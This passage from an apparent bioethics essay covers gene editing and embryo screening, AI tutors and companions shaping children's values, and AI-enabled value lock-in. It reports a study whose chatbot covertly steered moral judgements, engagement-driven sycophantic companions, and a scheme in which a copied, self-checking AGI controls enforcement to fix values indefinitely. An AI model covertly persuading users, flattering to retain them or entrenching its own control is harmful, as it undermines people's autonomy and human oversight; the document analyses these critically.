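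Douglas and Devolder (2022), in *Gene Editing, Identity and Benefit*, looked instead at what the parents would have done with the embryo if they had not edited it. If it had a grave disease, they would probably have discarded it, so the edit did not spare the child a life with the disease. If the condition was trivial, they might have implanted the embryo anyway, and then the edit did benefit the child. Benefit to the child therefore gives parents more reason to edit out small problems than large ones, which is an odd result for medicine.

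An edit affects a particular person if the same embryo would have been implanted without it. Few couples would discard a healthy embryo because it was likely to become a stubborn child, whereas many more would discard one with a fatal disease. By this test, editing temperament is more likely to affect a particular person than curing a fatal disease is. Sparrow's point still applies to couples who planned the edit from the start, because they would never have made that embryo otherwise.

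Sparrow also thought that people should be glad if editing benefits nobody in particular. If it did benefit particular children, parents would have a duty to enhance them, and the state might have grounds to enforce it. The duty would also reflect local prejudice, because the children with the best prospects in a racist or sexist society are those who don't face discrimination. Where teachers and employers reward docile girls, a duty to maximise welfare could require parents to make their daughters docile. Sparrow mentions in a note that the openness of a child's future would be an equally plausible measure. That measure would count against docility, but an edited daughter could not complain on that basis alone that she had lost a more open future, since on Sparrow's account one was never available to her.

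### What her parents could have done

McMahan and Savulescu (2023), in *Reasons and Reproduction*, reply that a child's complaint does not depend on what her parents would have done otherwise. They imagine parents who object to editing embryos but not to discarding them. The parents implant an embryo with a serious disorder that a doctor could have edited out. If they had not implanted it unedited, they would have discarded it, but their son can still complain that "they could have enabled me to be without it."

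McMahan and Savulescu answer Sparrow with a parallel case. A couple who want a child with a disorder insert a harmful gene into several embryos, then implant the one in which the disorder is most severe. If another embryo had been more severely affected, they would have implanted that one instead. Telling the child that she would otherwise never have existed would be a poor defence. McMahan and Savulescu conclude that the insertion was worse for her, and that removing the same gene in similar circumstances would be better for a child.

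The argument works equally well for dispositions. Suppose a couple edited eight embryos to make them servile and implanted the one that seemed likely to be the most servile. Sparrow's reasoning implies that their daughter has lost nothing. But her embryo could have developed into a more independent woman, and her parents prevented that. Their readiness to do the same to any of the other seven does little to excuse them.

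McMahan and Savulescu defend what they call the Two-Tier View. People have a reason to do what is better for a particular person, and a weaker, impersonal reason to bring a better-off person into existence instead of a worse-off one. Assuming that deafness is a disadvantage, they think that choosing a deaf embryo may be wrong but has no victim and should be legal, while editing a hearing embryo to make it deaf should be illegal. (McMahan gives this difference less weight than Savulescu does, because an early embryo has no present interest in its later life.)

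Their example closest to temperament is creativity. They suppose that the same genes dispose people to both artistic talent and bipolar disorder. One couple chooses an embryo with these genes over one without them, and another edits the genes into their only embryo. Both children grow up severely ill, with little chance to create anything. Only the edited child can say that she could have lived without the illness.

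That complaint is easy to make when the harm is an illness. A daughter edited to be mild can say that she could have been bolder. A daughter selected as an embryo for mildness cannot, because of the non-identity problem: choosing a different embryo would have produced a different person. But the edited daughter also has to show that being bolder would have been better for her, and Feinberg's circle remains because she judges both lives with the temperament her parents gave her. She would have a stronger complaint if the edit had left her unable to revise her values, though an edit that only made her easygoing would not do that.

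### Doubts about the comparison

Żuradzki (2024), in *Medical Treatment, Genetic Selection, and Gene Editing*, argues that both ways of choosing the comparison have problems. If the comparison is with what the parents would have done otherwise, there may be no fact about what that is. If it is enough that they could have implanted the embryo unedited, the strength of a moral reason depends on a possibility that may have been very remote. Unlike a patient, who exists whether or not the doctor treats her, an embryo may never become anybody. Żuradzki therefore proposes an extra class of "semi-person-affecting" reasons for editing. These would allow a complaint different from both Ruth's and Clara's, though its weight is unclear.

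In an earlier and more radical commentary, *Reasons to Genome Edit and Metaphysical Essentialism about Human Identity*, Żuradzki and Dranseika (2022) argue that the distinction between affecting a person and affecting who exists rests on a questionable belief that a person's identity depends essentially on the material they came from. Without that belief, selecting an embryo and editing one look more alike, and Clara might again have a complaint, as she might on Wolf's view.

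Bader (2024), in *Gene Editing vs. Genetic Selection*, accepts the distinction but argues that defenders of the Two-Tier View cannot use it consistently. Suppose a couple has three embryos. The first would have a life worth 5, the second a life worth 10, and the third a life worth 5 if unedited. Successful editing would raise the third to 10, but the risk of unwanted mutations lowers the expected value to 9. McMahan and Savulescu want the benefit to a particular person to justify editing, even though the expected value is one point below 10.

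Bader asks which alternatives that benefit counts against. If it counts only against implanting the same embryo unedited, it gives no reason to prefer the edited child at 9 to the selected child at 10, so the view favors selection. If it counts against every option, the view can favor editing, but it no longer favors saving people over creating them. For example, if you can either give a dying man twenty more years or arrange for a child who will live to 80 to be born instead of one who will live to 60, the Two-Tier View favors saving the man. But if there is also an option in which the longer-lived child would die at 60, creating her with a life of 80 years counts as a benefit to her, and the man loses his advantage. Bader adds that on either reading, a couple who decide in stages can end up with a worse result than one they could have had.

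This is a serious problem for parents who want advice on which method to use, but less serious for a daughter who wants to complain about being edited. Ruth, who was edited to be servile, compares her life with the one she could have had from the same embryo. The narrower reading of the benefit gives her that comparison, and she does not need to show that editing her was worse than selecting someone else.

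### Whose duty, and to whom

Wilkinson (2024), in *The Two-Tier Problem*, thinks that making a particular person worse off matters more only when the agent has a special duty to that person. In one example, Jack is sixty and will die now unless his doctor gives him a costly treatment that extends his life by one year. The same money could instead pay for screening, so that a woman who will live to 80 is born instead of one who would die at 60. Wilkinson suspects that many people in the doctor's position would treat Jack. But the preference for Jack fades if he has not been conceived yet and the treatment would give him the extra year decades from now. Jack would gain or lose the same year in both versions, so Wilkinson concludes that the extra weight given to his interests came from the doctor's relationship with him.

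On this view, a government deciding whether to let people edit or select temperaments should judge both practices by their results. Parents are in a different position because they may already have duties to the child they expect to have. This fits the idea of a right held in trust, which needs a trustee. But Wilkinson leaves open how much parents owe an early embryo, and that duty may be much weaker than their duty to a newborn.

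The law does not always require the comparison. Wilkinson cites a British case from 2021, *Toombes v Mitchell*, in which the court found a doctor negligent for not advising a woman to take folate before she conceived. Her daughter was born with spina bifida. With proper advice, the mother would have delayed conceiving and had a different child, yet the court held the doctor liable to the daughter.

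Editing dispositions also raises the question of whether the embryo would still become the same person. McMahan and Savulescu accept that a radical enough change would produce someone else, and simply assume that deafness is not such a change. Wilkinson notes that edits affecting the brain are among the most likely to produce a different person. Ruth would surely still be Ruth if she were slightly more patient. But if a person is essentially her psychology, turning Ruth into someone like Clara may replace her, and the more her parents changed her, the weaker her complaint would be. Wilkinson finds a similar implication hard to accept, that researchers worried about harmful mutations should prefer large edits to small ones. A decent reply on Ruth's behalf is that an early embryo has no psychology to replace, so the edit changes the course of a single life rather than replacing one person with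 another.

McGee and Prince (2025), in *Is germline genome-editing person-affecting or identity-affecting, and does it matter?*, hold that both sides are right. Editing affects a particular person in one sense, but this matters less when the aim is to have a healthy child. Since editing still carries risks, they judge selection morally better. A couple who only want a mild child would have even less justification for taking those risks. If they chose selection instead, their daughter also could not say they had made her worse off.

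### What parents can choose in 2026

Parents can already buy polygenic embryo screening. Most traits depend on many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the genomes of large numbers of people, and a clinic adds up the estimates to give each embryo a score. According to the review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, parents can get scores for psychiatric conditions, educational attainment, diabetes, height and skin tone. It adds that professional societies have warned that the method is not ready for clinics.

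In June 2025 the American company Nucleus Genomics announced an embryo-screening service covering 900 conditions for $5,999, with predictions of height, hair colour and eye colour to be added later. The website Human Progress reported that other companies often charged $15,000 to $20,000, and that a cycle of IVF cost another $15,000 to $30,000.

Among mental traits, the evidence is strongest for intelligence. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found that people with polygenic scores three standard deviations above the mean did about one to two standard deviations better in adult cognitive and educational outcomes. The relationship was linear, so each standard deviation of score corresponded to roughly a third to two thirds of a standard deviation in outcome.

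On this basis, choosing the highest-scoring of eight embryos would add roughly five to ten IQ points over the batch average, if the score worked as well among siblings as among strangers. With five embryos, the gain would be four to eight points. The estimate for eight assumes that siblings' scores spread about 0.7 times as widely as the whole population's. The highest of eight is on average 1.4 sibling standard deviations above their mean, which is about one population standard deviation.

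These figures are upper limits. Scores for traits linked to income and education partly reflect circumstances that run in families along with the genes. *Life without sex* explains that these scores therefore predict differences between families better than differences within one, such as those among a couple's embryos. The best-scoring embryo may also fail to implant, and *PEStimate*, a model of screening for disease, shows that earlier estimates were too high because they ignored this. *Foretelling the Future* points out that most of the evidence comes from models, since hardly anyone has followed the children.

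None of this gives parents much control over temperament. In the study of cognitive scores, people at opposite extremes showed almost no meaningful difference in behaviour problems, so choosing for intelligence would not produce a calmer child. Parents would need a separate score for mildness. Suppose one existed and explained 4 percent of the variation among siblings, which means a correlation of 0.2. Choosing the best of eight embryos would then give an expected gain of 0.28 standard deviations (0.2 × 1.4). The chosen daughter would be milder than an unscreened sibling about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. If the score explained 1 percent, the figure would be 54.

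Editing would not solve this problem, because it would have to change many variants safely, and He Jiankui could not cleanly change even one gene. Some variants also affect several traits. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* cites research linking higher IQ to a greater risk of Parkinson's disease.

So present genetics cannot produce Clara, and in the temperament case it can only make mildness a little more likely. The daughter would still be as able as her siblings to examine her temperament and resist it, so she has little reason to complain about the genetic influence itself. She is more likely to suffer from parents who feel entitled to what they paid for, as Davis feared. A couple could easily pay $30,000 to try to have a mild child, get a stubborn one, and spend eighteen years trying to change her.

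## AI tutors and companions as shapers of children's values (2022–2026)

Genetic screening gives parents little control over a child's temperament, and her values depend partly on who talks to her. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many children have been talking to chatbots as well as people. A company decides how each chatbot behaves and, as in the tutor case, may do so before the child exists.

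### How many children use AI

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86 percent had used AI in some form by March 2026, counting those who had read the AI summaries above search results. Sixty-seven percent had used chatbots, as had 58 percent of those aged 9 to 12. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a second survey, which put the figure for the younger group at nearly half, and for nine-year-olds at 36 percent. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

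It is hard to say how many children use AI for company, because surveys have used different questions. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that half of American teenagers used companions regularly. According to KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils and found that nearly two thirds used AI both for schoolwork and for company or comfort. Zhu's *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) cites a national survey in which only 12 percent of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice. For example, a teenager who once chatted with a cartoon character has used a companion, but was not necessarily looking for support.

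Few of these children seem captivated by AI. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's figures, only 11 percent of teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot", and 4 percent of young people named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without. Children's use of AI for advice is more relevant to their values. In the March survey, 49 percent of the children who used AI had asked it about decisions about their future or goals. Only 35 percent of all the children surveyed knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones.

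Younger children may meet AI in a toy. Łukasz Kamieński writes in The Hastings Center's *AI Toy Story* that companies sell chatbot toys for children as young as three, and cites sales of about 42 million toys in a year. Children may also meet AI at school. Duffy (2025) reported in *Nearly a third of American teens interact with AI chatbots daily* that OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have released tools for students and teachers and have set up a training academy with teachers' unions. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI and the government of El Salvador announced a plan to use xAI's chatbot Grok to tutor more than a million public school pupils, which would make one company the supplier of a tutor to most of the country's children.

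### From the company to the child

A chatbot starts as a model that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing, and it picks up attitudes common in that writing. Its developer then trains it to follow written rules of conduct. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. These rules cover, for example, when to refuse a request and how to discuss disputed questions. A business that builds a toy or tutor on the model usually adds its own instructions, which the child never sees.

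An AI tutor can adapt to a child by recalling things she said last month and fitting its examples and tone to what she likes. The company that makes the tutor decides how to measure its success. If the company rewards long and frequent conversations, later versions will tend to adopt whatever manner keeps children talking.

Drawing on consultations with developmental experts and companies, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) warns in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* that this favours chatbots that are always available and quick to agree. Teenagers learn partly from friction. When a friend is unexpectedly annoyed, a girl reconsiders what she said and gets practice at apologising. A companion that approves of everything deprives her of that, even if nobody at the company intended it.

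Some companies also shape children's values deliberately. Kamieński describes Miiloo, a Chinese plush toy that told testers Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China" and called this an established fact. A company that trains a tutor to encourage honesty does this too, though few parents would object.

The difference between intended shaping and side effects matters for only some complaints. Clayton's ban on enrolling children in a contested way of life concerns what the shaper intends, so it covers Miiloo's politics but not a companion's accidental flattery. But if constant flattery leaves a girl unable to bear disagreement, she has lost some ability to examine her values, whatever the company intended. An intermediate case is a company that keeps flattery because it has noticed that children stay longer when flattered. It may not want them to become vain or dependent, but that result would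 hardly be accidental.

### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

The most direct experiment on chatbots and moral judgement used young adults. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23. Each person read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, and rated how immoral each one was from 1 to 9. After rating a scenario, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated it again.

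In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. In the other four rounds, the chatbot talked about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. The chatbot ran on the same model in all eight rounds, and only its instructions differed.

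The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when it argued for leniency. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated the scenarios again, and the averages had shifted slightly further, to 4.7 and 6.8. (The figures for strictness come from only 26 people, because the others had not rated any scenario low enough.) Participants' views about how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed much less consistently.

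People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them, because extreme answers partly reflect mood or attention at the time. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so some of the apparent persuasion in these results could be this drift.

Teng and colleagues checked for drift by separating the high and low ratings in the neutral rounds. Over five minutes, those ratings stayed the same while ratings in the persuasion rounds changed, so drift does not explain the immediate change. Thinking hard about any scenario for five minutes might still moderate a strong opinion. The experiment cannot rule this out because every chatbot discussion of a scenario was meant to persuade.

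The two-week result is less secure. By then, high ratings from the neutral rounds had also fallen. Teng and colleagues take this as support for a lasting effect, because the persuaded ratings held steady over the same two weeks. But the persuaded ratings had already fallen on the first day. To show a lasting effect, the paper would need to report that they ended up further below their starting point than similar neutral ratings did, and it doesn't make that comparison. Its overall comparison at two weeks doesn't settle the question, because rises and falls in the neutral rounds cancel out.

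Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can like a salesman even when they know he is trying to influence them.

Even so, the experiment is a good model of what a tutor could do. The persuading chatbot asked questions and raised relevant considerations, such as foreseeable harm or pressure on the person involved, without lying. On Millum's account, changing someone's preferences by giving reasons is usually acceptable. But the chatbot chose its considerations to push in one direction, and it was instructed never to reveal which. A tutor also has years with a child, far longer than the five minutes the chatbot had for each scenario.

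### What is known about children

Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with children and a modern chatbot. The nearest is a very small study from 2018, *My Doll Says It's OK*, by Williams, Breazeal and colleagues. The researchers showed 40 children aged 4 to 10 short videos asking whether certain acts were OK, such as hitting another child or taking out a toy during snack time. Before the children answered a second time, 12 of them heard a talking doll, remotely controlled by a researcher, say that each act was OK, 14 heard an adult say so, and 14 heard neither.

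Children who heard the doll changed their answers on moral questions, such as the one about hitting, more often than children who heard nobody. Those who heard the adult mainly changed their answers about conventions, such as the one about snack time. In a second task, the researchers asked each child not to look inside a box while they were away. Six of 12 children opened it after the adult urged them to, but almost none did when the doll urged them. One boy told the doll that it was being very naughty and moved the box out of its reach.

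Only 12 children heard the doll, and the study made several comparisons, so the moral result could easily be chance. Williams and colleagues also suggest that some children may just have been testing the doll. But *Who will you imitate?* reports an earlier study that points the same way, in which children aged 7 to 9 went along with a group of small robots while adults resisted them. None of this shows that a machine can change what a child values a year later. In *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) describe a review of more than 30 policy documents and reports about children and AI, in which only about 5 percent of the research dealt with how children form relationships and attachments.

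*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies and found that knowing what a chatbot is doesn't stop children from treating it as a social being. A child may explain that people programmed it and then ask its favourite colour. When a chatbot falls silent, some children decide that it is hungry, tired or dead. Making it look like a tree or an emu makes little difference, because conversation is enough to make it seem alive. Giving an AI tutor a robot's face would probably not stop a five-year-old from treating it as a social being.

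Children under about seven already form friendships with chatbots. The review found evidence that older children recognise a chatbot's standard warnings about its limits, but found none for this age group. Romantic attachment appeared only among teenagers, though that finding rests on a single study. Most studies lasted only one or a few sessions, and hardly any looked closely at children under six. The girl in the tutor case starts her lessons at five, when researchers know least about how she would understand them.

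### What parents and experts worry about

In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology excerpts from real conversations between young people and AI characters. Parents worried that the characters might promote values that conflict with their family's beliefs, especially about sexual identity, sexual behaviour and politics. The experts worried more about social skills, because a chatbot gives a teenager no practice in reading faces or tones of voice.

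Parents also tended to react to single events, such as a flirtatious remark or a mention of suicide, while experts looked for patterns over time. The experts' approach is better for judging how values are shaped, because the influence can build up without any single conversation seeming alarming. Nora's parents made a life outside the village unthinkable by gently changing the subject, and an AI tutor could do the same over thousands of pleasant lessons.

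The parents' complaint also differs somewhat from the child's. When a tutor contradicts a family's religion, the parents may be upset because their daughter's future has become more open. The Amish fathers objected to high school for much the same reason. Any complaint the daughter has against the tutor must rest on more than her parents' disagreement with it.

### The three complaints against a tutor

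A person whose values others have shaped can complain that she has lost the ability to revise them, that those who shaped them used wrongful means, or that she has too few decent lives open to her. A girl born after a company sets her AI tutor's values might have any of these complaints or none.

A tutor can teach some moral views as settled and still leave them open to revision. Decent parents teach that cruelty is wrong without debating it, and their children can still think about why. The views remain revisable if the girl can, at sixteen, seriously consider that her tutor taught her something mistaken. Some teenagers today can do this with chatbots. In one of the posts Zhu analysed from a teenagers' forum, the writer had felt praised and appreciated by two chatbots before deciding that "it's just artificial connection". But that writer's generation grew up mostly without chatbots, and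 a girl who has had the same tutor since she was five has less to compare it with.

She may also depend on the tutor for the reasoning she would need to judge it. In the March survey, 16 percent of children who used AI for homework had trouble starting or finishing it without AI, rising to 28 percent among those who used AI for homework daily. Those answers concern homework, so they don't show that children depend on AI for moral thought. Still, if she has always worked out hard questions by talking to the tutor, she will naturally ask it whether it is right. Its answer might be fair, but she would have no independent way to tell.

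Schools could give the girl some practice. *Enhancing primary years AI literacy and ethics* (ADM+S Centre, 2026) describes an Australian project in which young children use a voice chatbot to explore sycophancy, the tendency of some AI systems to agree with whatever the user says. This is a sensible start, but it would not by itself teach her to notice which questions her tutor never raises.

Whether the company's means are objectionable depends on how open it is about them. If it publishes the values it has given the tutor, and the tutor says when it is taking a side, the company resembles a parent teaching by example and instruction. If it steers the child while hiding the direction, as the persuading chatbot in Hong Kong did, it resembles the hidden sales techniques that Millum finds questionable. Memory makes this worse, because a tutor with a record of her loneliness or her wish to seem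 grown up can choose the argument most likely to persuade her rather than the best one. Kamieński reports that the Chinese company FoloToy offers to give its toys the parents' voices. A small child would struggle to treat an opinion in her mother's voice like any other opinion.

The complaint about options looks the weakest of the three, since a tutor can give a child options that nobody else would.

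### The case for the tutor

A good AI tutor could have taught Barbara Miller, one of the teenagers in *Yoder*, algebra and biology on the farm. This would have given her a route into nursing if she later wanted one, and her parents could still have kept her out of the high school. Wisconsin would have found daily lessons with a competent tutor harder to reject than the Amish vocational school. The Amish would probably have disliked the AI tutor, and they would have been right to suspect that it would also shape her values.

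Nora might have gained even more, because a tutor that answered her questions about Lisbon would have supplied the independent influence that Hohl requires. Leuenberger, in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, adds that people can try out sides of themselves with an AI companion that they would be embarrassed to show anyone they know. Leuenberger writes about users in general, but this could matter a great deal to a teenager whose family would be horrified by what they saw.

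These benefits depend on who controls the tutor. Participants interviewed by Yu and colleagues suggested monitoring that follows each family's values. Parents have good reasons to want this, particularly for young children. But if parents can decide how a tutor answers every contested question, Nora's parents will make it change the subject too, and it will keep doing so for longer than any babysitter would. It would be better to let parents decide when their daughter may discuss certain subjects, but not how the tutor answers her questions about them.

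Access to an AI tutor can also narrow a child's life. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. In some classrooms described in those studies, children asked AI questions they would otherwise have asked their classmates, and quiet pupils asked their teachers even fewer questions than before. A child may therefore meet fewer people with different ways of life, even if the tutor teaches her about more of them.

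### Whether she can answer it back

Habermas thought that upbringing leaves a child freer than genetic design does because she can later challenge her parents. A father who keeps losing arguments with his daughter about eating meat may eventually change his mind and what the family eats. She can also argue with her AI tutor, but it will keep teaching the same things unless the company that runs it listens.

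A tutor can also fail in the opposite way, by giving in at once. If a girl objects to a rule about honesty and the tutor praises her point as thoughtful, then does the same when she changes her mind, she has nothing to test her reasons against. A parent's resistance shows her that somebody else believes something and has reasons for it. Leuenberger also notes that a companion knows only what the user chooses to tell it. The girl's mother can see that she is unkind to her brother, while the tutor gets only her side.

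A company could do better than either of these by having the tutor hold a position, explain it, and report the child's objection to people who review objections and sometimes change the rules. No single child would have much effect, but the same is true of a citizen who writes to a school board.

The company can also revise the tutor, which nobody can do with a genome. In the tutor case, the company sets the values in 2026, but companies now replace their leading models every few months. If the girl's tutor still has those values in 2036, people at the company have repeatedly chosen to keep them, and by then she exists and can object. The table compares the tutor with the other things that shape her.

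| Influence | Who chooses its content | What her objection can change | Who else receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | Chance, or parents who select or edit an embryo | Nothing about the genes themselves | Only an identical twin gets the same set |
| Parents | The parents, day by day | Their minds, sometimes | Her brothers and sisters |
| School | Officials and teachers | A lesson today, the curriculum slowly | A town or a country |
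| AI tutor | A company, partly before she exists | The conversation at once, the rules only if the company listens | Possibly millions of children |

An AI tutor is most like a school, except that its lessons are private and tailored to one child. Parents and journalists can read a textbook and criticize it, but normally only the child sees what her tutor's lessons contain over the years, and she can't easily find out whether a friend is being taught something different. But researchers can put the same question to a copy of the tutor ten thousand times and publish the answers, which they can't do with a parent.

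### One tutor and a million parents

The tutor also differs from an ordinary parent in its scale, even if it is no more biased. Suppose that any given parent has a 5 percent chance of passing on some prejudice, and that a company has the same chance of building it into a tutor that every child uses. Either way, one child in twenty ends up with the prejudice on average. When parents pass it on independently, a girl who has it will almost certainly have classmates who don't, and she will find out that people disagree. The tutor passes it on to every child or to none, so a girl who has it will find that her friends agree with her.

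This is why Feinberg's wish for a random assortment of influences matters more for tutors than for families. He could allow parents to press their own convictions because other children's parents were pressing different ones. Real parents are less independent than the example assumes, of course, and whole towns have shared a prejudice for centuries. A single tutor might have freed some of those children. But it would have freed them by giving all of them the same teacher, and its own mistakes would then be harder to notice. (If adults also take their opinions from AI and later models learn from what those adults write, a mistake may reinforce itself across a whole population.)

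Having several tutors from different companies would help, as long as the tutors differed. A country has more reason to worry if it gives all its pupils one product, or if its schools choose among ten products built on the same model. Jayathilake and Ma found that 28 of their 35 studies used OpenAI's models, so even the research on children and chatbots is largely about one company's products.

### Rules about values

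Most rules on children and AI deal with safety risks such as sexual content, self-harm and loss of privacy. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child went further in its General Comment 25 (2021), which interprets the Convention on the Rights of the Child for the digital environment. The committee asks governments to identify and prohibit practices that manipulate children's thoughts and beliefs or interfere with their freedom of thought. It also says automated systems should not influence children's behaviour or emotions, or limit their opportunities or development.

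The clause about influence makes more sense as a ban on manipulation and on closing off a child's future than as a literal rule, which would exclude every tutor because teaching changes how children behave. The committee's wording comes closer to Feinberg's right than any law on companion chatbots does. But a general comment only guides the countries that have ratified the convention and does not bind them as a statute would. The United States, where most of the leading chatbot companies are based, has never ratified the convention.

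Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use deceptive techniques, or exploit weaknesses due to age, to distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This would cover a toy that frightens a child into spending money, but probably not a tutor that makes a child content to be incurious, because the harm would be hard to identify.

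American states have focused on AI companions. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users that they are not talking to a human and to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. California's, in force since January 2026, adds protections for users the company knows are minors, including break reminders at least every three hours and measures against sexually explicit material. Children can receive all these reminders without learning what values their companions encourage.

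Two American bills came closer to addressing how children's values form. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. Washington State's House Bill 2225, from 2026, targets manipulative ways of prolonging a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, such as excessive praise meant to create attachment. Both bills addressed how chatbots influence children but left companies to decide which values the chatbots encourage.

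China regulates the values themselves. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and Miiloo's answer about Taiwan is what one might expect from a toy made under such rules. A liberal government would not want to copy these rules, and on Clayton's principles it should not use AI tutors or schools to prescribe a religion or an ideal of life.

A government could regulate how AI tutors teach by requiring companies to publish the values they build in, let outsiders test whether tutors steer children's values over many lessons, and give children a way to raise objections with the people who write the rules. Participants interviewed by Yu and colleagues proposed a simple way to publish those values, a card for each AI character that states its values and likely behaviour. Such ideas are mostly untried. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and found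 that, for most risks, researchers had only proposed safeguards. Few had built any and even fewer had evaluated them, and the evaluations often measured technical performance instead of whether children were better protected.

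## AI systems that could fix values across generations (2022–2026)

The founders in the preservation case want what philosophers call value lock-in, in which a set of values becomes very hard or impossible to change, for one society or for all. *Value lock-in* (2022), an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it more strictly, as a state in which nobody can change the values that determine the long-term future of life from Earth. A much smaller lock-in is enough to take away a child's open future, since the values around her need only stay fixed for her lifetime.

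Founders, churches and parents have long tried to fix the values of their successors. They have mostly failed, because they die and their successors form their own views. AI could change this if powerful people used a durable system to enforce their values. Values could also become fixed without anyone planning it, if AI systems learned what people value and kept repeating those values back to them.

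### A constitution that checks its own judges

The philosopher William MacAskill made the deliberate route widely known in *What We Owe the Future* (August 2022). He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. People can copy software exactly, so an AGI could outlast every machine it runs on. In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson quotes three ways MacAskill thought people could use this to extend their values into the future: building AGI agents that share their goals, writing the goals directly into an AGI, or uploading their own minds.

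That October, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman worked out in *AGI and Lock-in* how an institution might fix its values in place. MacAskill retells their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose a government with no serious rival wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It puts the AGI in charge of the country, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the text is unclear. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all.

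An AGI that keeps learning may gradually come to interpret the constitution differently, as human judges do. To prevent this, the government also keeps the original AGI and reloads it from time to time to check its successors. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do.

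Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of society as locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. MacAskill likes this definition partly because it covers rulers who could change their minds but never will.

Enforcement alone would leave people free to hate the constitution in private. MacAskill thinks the citizens of a future dictatorship are more likely to endorse it, because someone will have designed them to. Most new beings would probably be AIs, whose makers can choose their preferences, and with enough technology parents could choose their children's preferences too. These citizens would be like Clara, the contented daughter whose parents chose her for servility. A ruler who knew they would never rebel would not need to spy on them.

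This could happen without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and newcomers hold better views. MacAskill suspects moral progress may work similarly. If all parents chose children who would agree with them, society would lose the newcomers who see its mistakes, even if each couple meant well. Current embryo screening gives parents nowhere near this much control.

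Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software lasts too, but it still goes wrong as the systems around it change. An immortal AI would also need to defeat its competitors. Hanson thinks this could plausibly happen only if a single AI very quickly became more capable than all of humanity, which he considers unlikely.

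His examples count more against immortality in general than against the scheme of Finnveden et al. A city's values change because new people run it and nobody can ask its founders what they meant. Reloading the original AGI is designed to prevent this. But a government that dislikes the original's verdicts can stop loading it, unless the AGI already controls the army. The scheme's permanence therefore depends on giving the AGI that control, which even a confident founder might hesitate to do. The scheme also assumes that people can give an AGI precisely the goal they intend, and the methods for doing so are still imperfect.

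A broader doubt is that almost no values in history have lasted. One reader commenting on Schliesser's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) found it narcissistic to suppose that values are open to influence now but will soon be fixed for millions of years. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but then settles in one slot. Values kept changing because people died, could not determine what their successors would want, and faced new inventions and foreign rivals, and he thinks technology could remove each of these causes. His personal estimate is that the variance in how good the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The roulette comparison shows that past change does not guarantee future change, but it gives no evidence that values are starting to settle.

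The sceptics have a good case against the idea that values could be fixed for as long as civilisation lasts. But even if the founders' system broke down in 2400, that would be too late to help someone born in 2100.

### Beliefs that come back as evidence

Values could also become fixed without a ruler planning it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes a loop in which developers train AI on what people write and do, people ask AI what to think and do, and their changed behaviour becomes training data for the next AI. Engineers worry about models getting worse when trained on other models' output, and can reduce that problem by keeping old human texts and filtering out machine-written ones. But filtering wouldn't catch an essay that someone wrote herself using opinions she took from a chatbot the year before.

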